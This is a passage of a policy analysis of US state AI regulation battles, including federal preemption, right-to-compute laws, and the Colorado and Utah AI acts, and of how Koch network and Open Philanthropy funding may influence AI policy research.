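Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Supporters argue that an AI product sold online reaches every state at once, so its maker may have to follow 50 sets of rules. Much of the cost of complying is fixed. A lawyer charges about the same to explain a Colorado statute to a five-person startup as to Google, but the startup has far less revenue to cover it. Americans for Prosperity warned of a "massive compliance cost regime" that would stifle competition.

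Counts of state AI bills exaggerate the regulatory burden, since most bills fail. Morabito reports in *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026), a guide from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), that state legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and that about 118 became law. Many of these laws are narrow. By April 2025, 35 states had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), and ALEC itself recommends such laws. The number of broad and conflicting duties a small company faces would be a better measure of the burden.

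Opponents reply that preemption without a federal standard would remove state protections without replacing them. Supporters answer that older laws against fraud and discrimination already apply to AI. That is a fair answer for a lender whose software discriminates, but not for a state law that requires AI developers to publish safety plans, because usually no older law imposes the same requirement.

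Thierer proposed a "learning period" moratorium in a May 2024 paper for R Street, and Americans for Prosperity used the same phrase ten months later. Its filing described a pause for "Congress and federal regulators", which leaves unclear whether the pause would also apply to the states. But its precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, did bind the states, so the group probably meant to include them. A ban on most state AI regulation would go much further than that law, which covered only certain taxes.

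House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into their 2025 tax and spending bill. Thierer testified in favor of it before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on May 21, the day before the House passed the bill. The committee had approved the moratorium a week before he testified, so his testimony can't have been its source. His 2024 paper could have been the source, and it is the best evidence that the idea passed from a think tank into the bill.

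In the Senate, supporters tied the ban to states' broadband money. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn reached a compromise, but it quickly fell apart, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* attributes the removal to objections from advocates of states' rights and of AI and children's online safety.

Americans for Prosperity's role in that fight is harder to establish. DeSmog reports that the group spent $20 million campaigning for the bill as a whole and claimed more than 1,500 meetings with lawmakers. But DeSmog's account concerns taxes and energy, and the group celebrated the bill's passage even though the moratorium had been removed. The group wanted a moratorium, as its March filing shows, but its spending on the wider bill doesn't prove that it lobbied for that clause.

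The administration then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. The law firm Mintz, in *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), points out that an executive order can't preempt state law by itself. The administration still has to win in court under existing statutes or persuade Congress to act.

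By then the AI industry had become a major force for preemption. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reports that Leading the Future, a political committee backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, had raised more than $125 million, and that Meta had put $45 million into a group fighting state AI bills. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, finds a personal link between the industry campaign and the Koch network. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, and is a director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which a watchdog group has traced to the network. This link does not show that money passed between them, and the industry had its own reasons to want preemption.

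Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states go further. That would address the worry about a gap, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

### The right to compute

Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) tells state legislators that new AI regulations aren't necessary at present. It instead recommends bills that restrain the government, starting with the Right to Compute Act, which the group says it supported. Montana enacted the first such law in April 2025.

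The Montana act lets the state restrict the lawful private use of computing resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Courts call this test strict scrutiny and normally reserve it for restrictions on fundamental rights, such as free speech. The government often loses under it. In effect, the law adopts permissionless innovation by putting the burden of proof on the state.

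The act also requires a risk-management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure such as a power plant or water system. The original bill would have required operators to be able to shut the AI system off and return to human control, but legislators removed that requirement, as MultiState explains.

ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for other states, matches Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) almost word for word in its preamble and central rule. ALEC probably copied Montana. Power 107, a local radio site, describes the model as based on Montana's bill in *ALEC urges states to adopt ‘light-touch’ AI regulation*. The wording is consistent with this. ALEC's version mentions risk-management policies for AI-run infrastructure as an example of a compelling interest but has no section requiring one, so the mention looks like a remnant of a longer text. Barkley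 and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, credit the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, with helping to pass the law. Both now work at the Abundance Institute and used to work at Mercatus, and Barkley also worked at Stand Together Trust.

ALEC's model bill then spread to other states. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* presents the New Hampshire bill as building on that model. The New Hampshire House passed the bill in March 2026 after a 15–0 committee vote, but the Senate sent it to further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), and it did not become law. An Ohio committee approved an amended version of that state's bill in June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by August. South Carolina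 legislators also introduced a right-to-compute bill.

These laws may do less than either side expects. A legislature can't normally bind its successors, so a later one could pass an AI statute and declare that the statute meets the test. Courts might still enforce the right against state agencies, cities and counties. A constitutional amendment would be much stronger, but the New Hampshire House rejected one.

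The Taxpayers Protection Alliance says in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it drafted ALEC's AI tax bill, which ALEC members adopted in July 2025. The bill would stop states from taxing AI services more heavily than similar services. Six months later, Americans for Prosperity recommended it in the playbook but noted that no state had enacted it.

### Utah's learning laboratory

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, combines light regulation with some consumer protection. Businesses must disclose their use of generative AI in certain situations, and a company that breaks consumer law can't avoid liability by claiming that its chatbot was responsible. The act also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a "learning laboratory" where officials study new uses of AI before recommending rules.

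The laboratory includes a regulatory sandbox. A company can apply for a temporary agreement that reduces its penalties, or gives it time to correct violations, while it tests a product under agreed safeguards. The first agreement was with ElizaChat, a developer of a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. The sandbox gives regulators evidence about a product before harm becomes widespread, which Thierer's critics say regulators lack. It works less well for risks that a small trial can't reveal.

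In 2025 legislators narrowed the disclosure rules and extended the act to July 2027, when it will expire unless they renew it again. Thierer had long recommended expiry dates for technology laws, but such dates are common, so this one is weak evidence of his influence.

Morabito promotes a model act with the same two institutions under almost the same names, so ALEC probably borrowed them from Utah. The Americans for Prosperity playbook praises a different Utah program, the state Office of Regulatory Relief's sandbox for all industries. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, which the foundation funds, is also in Utah, but its location is not evidence that it helped write the AI act.

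### Colorado's AI Act and the discrimination bills

Colorado's 2024 act was the first broad state law on AI discrimination. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. The act would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it called for annual impact assessments.

Colorado's AI law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. They failed to agree on changes in 2025 and instead postponed it to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged the law in federal court, and the court stayed enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing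 For No Longer Exists* (2026).

In May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps duties to disclose and document the use of AI in important decisions, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

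Groups in and around the Koch network had repeatedly attacked the old law, but often to other audiences. Americans for Prosperity criticized it to the White House. The Abundance Institute (2025) listed it under "State Polices Not to Follow" in a presentation to Montana legislators. These attacks may have discouraged other states from copying the law, but they don't explain why Colorado changed course. Other causes are more obvious. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* points to years of negotiation and to technology companies' warnings that they would avoid the state, while Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) emphasizes pressure from the governor and the federal government.

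Thierer had a more visible effect on similar bills elsewhere. In early 2025, legislators from several states were coordinating their proposals through a working group that the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, helped to run. R Street and Mercatus targeted the forum, and on January 24 Thierer challenged its chief executive on social media about its role. The forum withdrew a month later, saying it wanted to keep its reputation for political neutrality. This account comes from an article that R Street republished as *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. Given the order of events, the criticism probably contributed to the withdrawal.

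Virginia's governor vetoed that state's bill in March, and the sponsor of the Texas bill greatly narrowed his. Texas later enacted the narrower version, which took effect in January 2026. Consumer advocates criticized the bills too, but unlike the free-market groups, they thought the bills were too weak. A company could avoid the requirements by having a person review the AI's decisions, even if that person merely approved them.

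### Deepfakes and free speech

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) opposes many AI rules on First Amendment grounds. Its president, Greg Lukianoff, warned a House subcommittee in February 2024 that overregulation could limit AI's value as a source of knowledge. FIRE argues that a false or manipulated political video is still speech, and that the government may punish it only under established exceptions such as fraud and defamation. A broader ban would also cover satire, and officials would have to decide which political messages were deceptive.

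A federal judge accepted much of this reasoning in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Christopher Kohls had used an AI-generated voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. California then passed AB 2839, which allowed lawsuits over materially deceptive election content and required a label on parodies. Kohls argued that a label of the required size would fill his entire screen. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", but left in place a disclosure rule for audio-only content. He ruled against the law again in August 2025. The case supports FIRE's argument, though the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, not FIRE, represented Kohls.

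The ruling concerned political speech and does not settle whether laws against sexual deepfakes are valid. A state has a stronger case for those laws, because such images can seriously harm a private person and the state can ban them without judging anyone's politics. ALEC's model bills would make it a crime to distribute the images without the subject's consent. This is one of the few areas where ALEC thinks existing law falls short.

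## Does the money shape the research?

Critics who say that Koch money shapes research may mean any of three things. The donor might tell researchers what to conclude. It might choose to fund researchers who already agree with it. Or it might amplify some views by paying for more staff, events and publicity than their supporters would otherwise have.

Direction is the most serious charge and needs the strongest evidence, such as a contract that specifies conclusions, a draft rewritten at the donor's request, or a grant that ended after an unwelcome finding. Selection requires evidence only that the donor knew the researchers' views and chose them partly for that reason. Amplification requires comparing the attention an idea received with the attention it would have received without the money. Nobody can observe the latter directly, although the size of the grants gives some idea of the effect.

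### Seventy-two agreements

Most of the evidence comes from contracts between the foundation and universities. Kamola, Supple and Wilson (2025), in *From Direct to Diffuse Donor Influence*, examined 72 of them, signed from 1990 to 2024. They found that contracts signed through 2013 gave donors considerable control over faculty hiring, and most let donors sit on hiring committees. Later contracts follow a template that emphasizes academic freedom, but they often pay for a center run by a named person. According to the paper, this still gives the donor considerable influence over the work done on campus.

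The 72 contracts are the ones that were available, so they may not be typical. The foundation says it supports more than 350 programs at over 200 organizations. Older contracts often become public because of a dispute or a public-records request, so the early ones among the 72 could be worse than average.

The authors are also critics of the foundation. Kamola directs a center at the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which publishes the journal, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How a network of pink slime news sites and conservative activists*. He and Wilson have written a book attacking Koch's campus spending. Their views don't change the early contracts' terms on hiring committees, but matter more for the later contracts, where the claim of hidden influence is an interpretation.

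*The Charles Koch Foundation and Contracted Universities*, an earlier study in the *Journal of Academic Ethics* (2019), makes the stronger claim that many contracts required universities to employ professors who agreed to promote the foundation's philosophy of minimal business regulation. Such a promise would come close to directing the research. Neither the foundation's current template nor its 2018 contract with George Mason University contains one.

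### The George Mason agreements

In April 2018 George Mason released a set of old gift agreements to Samantha Parsons, a former student who worked for the activist group UnKoch My Campus. CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* reports that the agreements let donors name two of the five members of the committees that selected professors. They also let the foundation appoint members of advisory boards, which could recommend firing a professor who failed to meet agreed standards.

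The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, said that donors did not control academic decisions. He wrote that academic freedom was "never for sale", and four years later, in an email reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Tyler Cowen, Koch Brothers Funding, Mercatus Center, George Mason University* (2018), he said that all but the earliest agreements explicitly left final decisions on appointments to university procedures. But he also admitted that the agreements "fall short of the standards of academic independence" he expected.

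The foundation gave two accounts of its role in hiring, a week apart. In *An open letter to our current and future university partners* (2018), it said the agreements had given it "a say in recommending candidates", whom the faculty could then reject. But John Hardin, the foundation's director of university relations, who had also signed that letter, denied in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press* (2018) that donors had a say in hiring or firing. The denial is true only if "a say" means the power to decide, since someone who helps choose the candidates influences who gets the job.

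The gifts supported economics posts, not AI research, and the latest dates from 2011, three years before Thierer published *Permissionless Innovation*. The agreements show how the foundation once dealt with a university, but are weak evidence about AI research today.

CBS also reported on emails between George Mason's law dean and Leonard Leo of the Federalist Society, in which Leo asked about applicants and welcomed a faculty hire. Leo represented an anonymous donor who gave $20 million when the law school took Antonin Scalia's name. The foundation gave $10 million at the same time, but the emails are not evidence of the foundation's conduct.

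Cabrera ordered a review of all donor agreements that supported faculty posts. In May 2019 the university adopted a policy requiring donors' conditions to be in writing, which makes them public records, according to The Conversation's *Why some public universities get to keep their donors secret*. The AAUP credits a campaign by its local chapter, the faculty senate and students.

The campaigners had less success in court. A group called Transparent GMU requested Koch gift agreements from 2008 to 2012, but the George Mason University Foundation refused to provide them. In December 2019 the Virginia Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state's public-records law did not cover the foundation. The opinion in *Transparent GMU, et al. v. George Mason University, et al.* (Powell, 2019) describes the foundation as a private corporation with about $400 million in assets that received only $13,600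 from the university in 2017.

The trial judge had ruled that the university's own gift acceptance committee was subject to the law. Outsiders may therefore be able to learn what conditions the university accepted, but they still can't demand the university foundation's files. FIRE has proposed a model law that would make public institutions disclose the date, amount and conditions of every grant. Such a law might not reach the university foundation either, because the foundation is private.

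### A dispute over Florida State

The foundation and its critics disagree about its role in hiring at Florida State University. A 2008 agreement created an advisory board with two economics professors and one foundation representative. AlterNet's *Investigation Reveals the Extent the Koch Empire Is Willing to Go* (2017) reports that the foundation appointed the professors, and that the board vetoed 34 of the 52 candidates the faculty proposed for the first post. The foundation says in its 2018 letter that it never used its option to have a representative review candidates.

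Both accounts could be true if the foundation had chosen the two professors who did the rejecting. *Examples of Koch demanding undue influence* (2016), a document critical of Koch in the University of Kentucky senate's files, says that Florida State's faculty senate investigated in 2011 and found that the agreement allowed "undue, outside influence".

### "Partners call the shots"

The foundation says that after the Florida State dispute, it asked outside academics to review its contracts and then rewrote its standard contract. Its current giving standards, published in *Who We Support*, state that "Partners call the shots" and that every grant follows the recipient's usual procedures for hiring and curriculum.

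The newer contracts mostly support the claim about hiring. In March 2018, a month before the old agreements became public, the foundation agreed to give up to $5 million for three economics posts at George Mason. The Charles Koch Foundation's *George Mason University Foundation Gift Agreement* (2018) leaves the selection and evaluation of the professors to the university's "sole discretion". It also provides for them to be affiliated with the Mercatus Center if Mercatus approves, but Mercatus could not refuse them the job.

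The foundation keeps much more control over the money. The George Mason contract and the foundation's template, *Grant Agreement* (2021), both require the recipient to submit a new request each year, which the foundation may turn down. The template also lets the foundation end a grant if the programs "are not advancing the Center's Mission". According to notes on the template, yearly approval lets professors change course and lets the donor reconsider if the project's focus changes substantially.

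UnKoch My Campus' *Violations of Academic Freedom, Faculty Governance, and Academic Integrity* (2016) quotes David Koch, Charles's late brother, describing the family's approach more bluntly: if recipients "start doing things we don't agree with, we withdraw funding". The remark appeared in a 2007 book, long before the current template, but yearly approval would still make it easy to withdraw funding.

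The pressure this creates depends on the researcher's job. Tenured professors keep their posts even if the foundation stops paying, and under George Mason's proposal, the university was to take over the three economists' funding after the initial period. A policy center that loses its grant may have to lay people off. None of these documents shows the foundation ending a grant because of a researcher's conclusions. Still, people who need a donor's approval every year may avoid work they expect the donor to dislike, and that would leave no record.

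The foundation is fairly open about selection. It says on its website that before partnering with scholars, "we learn about their past research projects". It declines proposals that don't fit its vision. The template has a blank for the name of the center's director, whom the university must already have chosen through its normal procedures, so the foundation knows whose work it is supporting.

Most funders choose people and subjects this way. A critic quoted by Inside Higher Ed accepted that the Kochs could fund posts for people who study economic freedom, as long as they did not control what position those people took. That condition is reasonable for a single grant, but a donor that funds many scholars with similar views can change the balance of a field while still meeting it.

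The foundation's promise to publish all its major multi-year university agreements is harder to accept as stated. The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group critical of the Koch network, found that the foundation gave George Mason and its university foundation $68.4 million from 2018 to 2022. The three George Mason agreements on the Koch foundation's website account for only about $12.3 million. Some of the rest may have been single-year gifts or money for Mercatus, which the promise might not cover. The foundation could clear this up by publishing the purpose of each payment.

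### The foundation's AI grants

At least one foundation grant was specifically for AI policy. Arizona State University's *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence* lists $460,000 from the foundation for a project that ran from September 2019 to June 2022. Soft law means standards, codes of conduct and other rules that courts can't enforce. The subject suits a funder that favors light regulation, although a researcher could conclude that soft law doesn't work.

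Charles Koch Foundation's *UCLA Brings Together Engineering and Law Scholars* (2020) announced a larger grant with a broader purpose, $4 million for an institute that would study AI, robotics, digital speech and other technologies. The institute had other donors, and UCLA Law's *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech* (2020) puts the total at $10.25 million over five years. One of its directors, John Villasenor, was also a fellow at the Brookings Institution, so the foundation was not funding only people from its own circle. The foundation's announcement linked to the UCLA contract, but the foundation's web page of major agreements doesn't list the contract.

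The Charles Koch Foundation gave the Nebraska technology center $1.3 million, according to the foundation's *New center at University of Nebraska will explore the changing relationship* (2020). The center also received $3.5 million from the Menard family. Its early work covered rural internet access, agriculture and the First Amendment.

These grants are some evidence that the foundation chooses researchers who already share its views, but no evidence that it dictates their conclusions. The careers of the best-known AI writers suggest the same. Thierer kept arguing for permissionless innovation after he left Mercatus for R Street, so he evidently believed in it. Ball's views on catastrophic risk changed while he worked at organizations with Koch support, which would be surprising if donors were dictating conclusions.

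The amplification claim is the most plausible of the three. In Truthout's *Koch funding for campuses comes with dangerous strings attached*, Wilson and Kamola describe an "academic ecosystem" with its own journals, conferences, professional organizations and centers, and say that sympathetic media promote its ideas. A scholar whose views fit can find a job, a publisher and an audience within it. The network is big enough to have this effect. The Center for Media and Democracy calculates that 34 Koch organizations spent a net $833 million in 2023, most of it through groups focused on policy and politics. But AI was a small part of that spending, and Thierer and Ball might have found other backers.

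### Koch, Inc.'s commercial interests

Koch, Inc., formerly Koch Industries, could profit from some of the policies the network supports. It refines oil and sells natural gas, and data centers are increasing the demand for power. DeSmog reports that Koch announced a partnership in 2020 with the software company C3 AI to improve its industrial operations. Koch also builds data centers through Edged, which its real estate arm launched in 2024, according to *Koch Rides the Data Center Boom* (Wiener, 2026). The article says Edged owns seven data centers in the United States and has six more proposed or in development. In late July 2026 Koch began exploring a sale of Edged and attracted bids reaching $15 billion or more.

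These interests explain the network's energy policies much better than its opposition to AI safety laws. Faster permits save a data-center owner time and money. A law that makes OpenAI publish its safety tests costs Koch, Inc. little or nothing, unless it slows AI development enough to reduce demand for data centers. Thierer also published his doctrine ten years before Koch launched Edged, which counts against a simple commercial explanation.

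The strongest evidence of a commercial motive involves Americans for Prosperity, not the foundation. *Why is the Koch's Dark Money Group Trying to Kill Vermont's Data*, from the Vermont advocacy group VPIRG, criticizes Americans for Prosperity for opposing a Vermont bill that would restrict fossil-fuel generation at data centers and protect other customers from the centers' costs. VPIRG points out that Koch builds data centers. A believer in free markets might well object to the fuel restriction, but should have less trouble with making data centers cover their own costs. Because the bill combined the two, we can't tell which part Americans for Prosperity opposed.

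Charles Koch's libertarian politics are much older than the AI boom. The Center for Public Integrity's *Kochs key among small group quietly funding legal assault* reports that he provided $500,000 to get the Cato Institute started in 1977. In January 2020, *The Koch political network has given itself a new job* (Brody, 2020) reported that his network was urging technology companies to resist government demands for access to encrypted devices. An oil refiner has no obvious commercial reason to take that position. The network has also opposed President Trump on tariffs, but this is weaker evidence of principle because tariffs can raise a manufacturer's costs.

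Koch has not entirely separated principle from business. Common Dreams (2023) quotes him urging businesspeople to support only academic programs that "contribute in some way to our individual companies" or to free enterprise in general. For an oil company, these two goals usually lead to the same policy, so readers can't tell from most of the network's positions which goal came first.

### Open Philanthropy and the AI companies

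Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, faces similar accusations from the other side of the AI debate. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it funds much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

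Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that such fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon replied that it doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or send them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had not played an active role in choosing or placing the fellows.

| | Charles Koch Foundation | Open Philanthropy |
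|---|---|---|
| Examples of AI-related grants | $460,000 to Arizona State; $4 million to UCLA for law and technology, including AI | $5.5 million to the think tank RAND for AI risk; $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also studies other technologies |
| Disclosure of purpose | "General operating support" for every grant in 2024, but some contracts are public | Named a specific purpose for the RAND grant; would not give an updated total for Horizon |
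| Support for particular people | Centers with named directors | RAND's grant was for its chief executive to spend; a 2020 grant went specifically to one researcher at another think tank |
| Route into government | Grantees publish research and testify; the foundation may not lobby | Grantees do the same, and Horizon pays fellows who work in government |
| Related business interest | Koch, Inc. sells fuels and builds data centers | Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic |

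Open Philanthropy has given far more than the foundation in grants that are clearly for AI. Its RAND grant alone was larger than the foundation's Arizona State and UCLA grants combined. But the comparison understates Koch support because it leaves out Stand Together Trust and whatever Mercatus spends on AI from the foundation's gifts.

Neither funder's record contains good evidence that it directed the research it funded. RAND and CSET both say that donors don't influence their conclusions, but they would say this whether or not it was true. Dependence on one donor is easier to document at CSET, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, than at Mercatus, whose original donors are mostly unknown.

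There is better evidence that both funders select people or projects that match their interests. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", while also valuing ideological diversity. The Charles Koch Foundation looks for projects that fit its vision. Any objection to one practice largely applies to the other.

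Both funders also amplify the views they favor, but Horizon gave its fellows more direct access to legislation. Senators can ignore a Mercatus paper more easily than an adviser in their own office. Horizon's defenders reply that Congress has too few staff who understand technology and would otherwise rely more on corporate lobbyists.

The business interests are harder to compare. Critics argue that licensing would protect leading companies such as Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy says the rules would raise costs for those companies, and Moskovitz has promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

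Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, nearly three times what the Charles Koch Foundation paid out for all purposes in 2024. That money went toward winning elections, not research. Not all of it favored light regulation, since Anthropic and the donors behind Leading the Future supported opposing groups.
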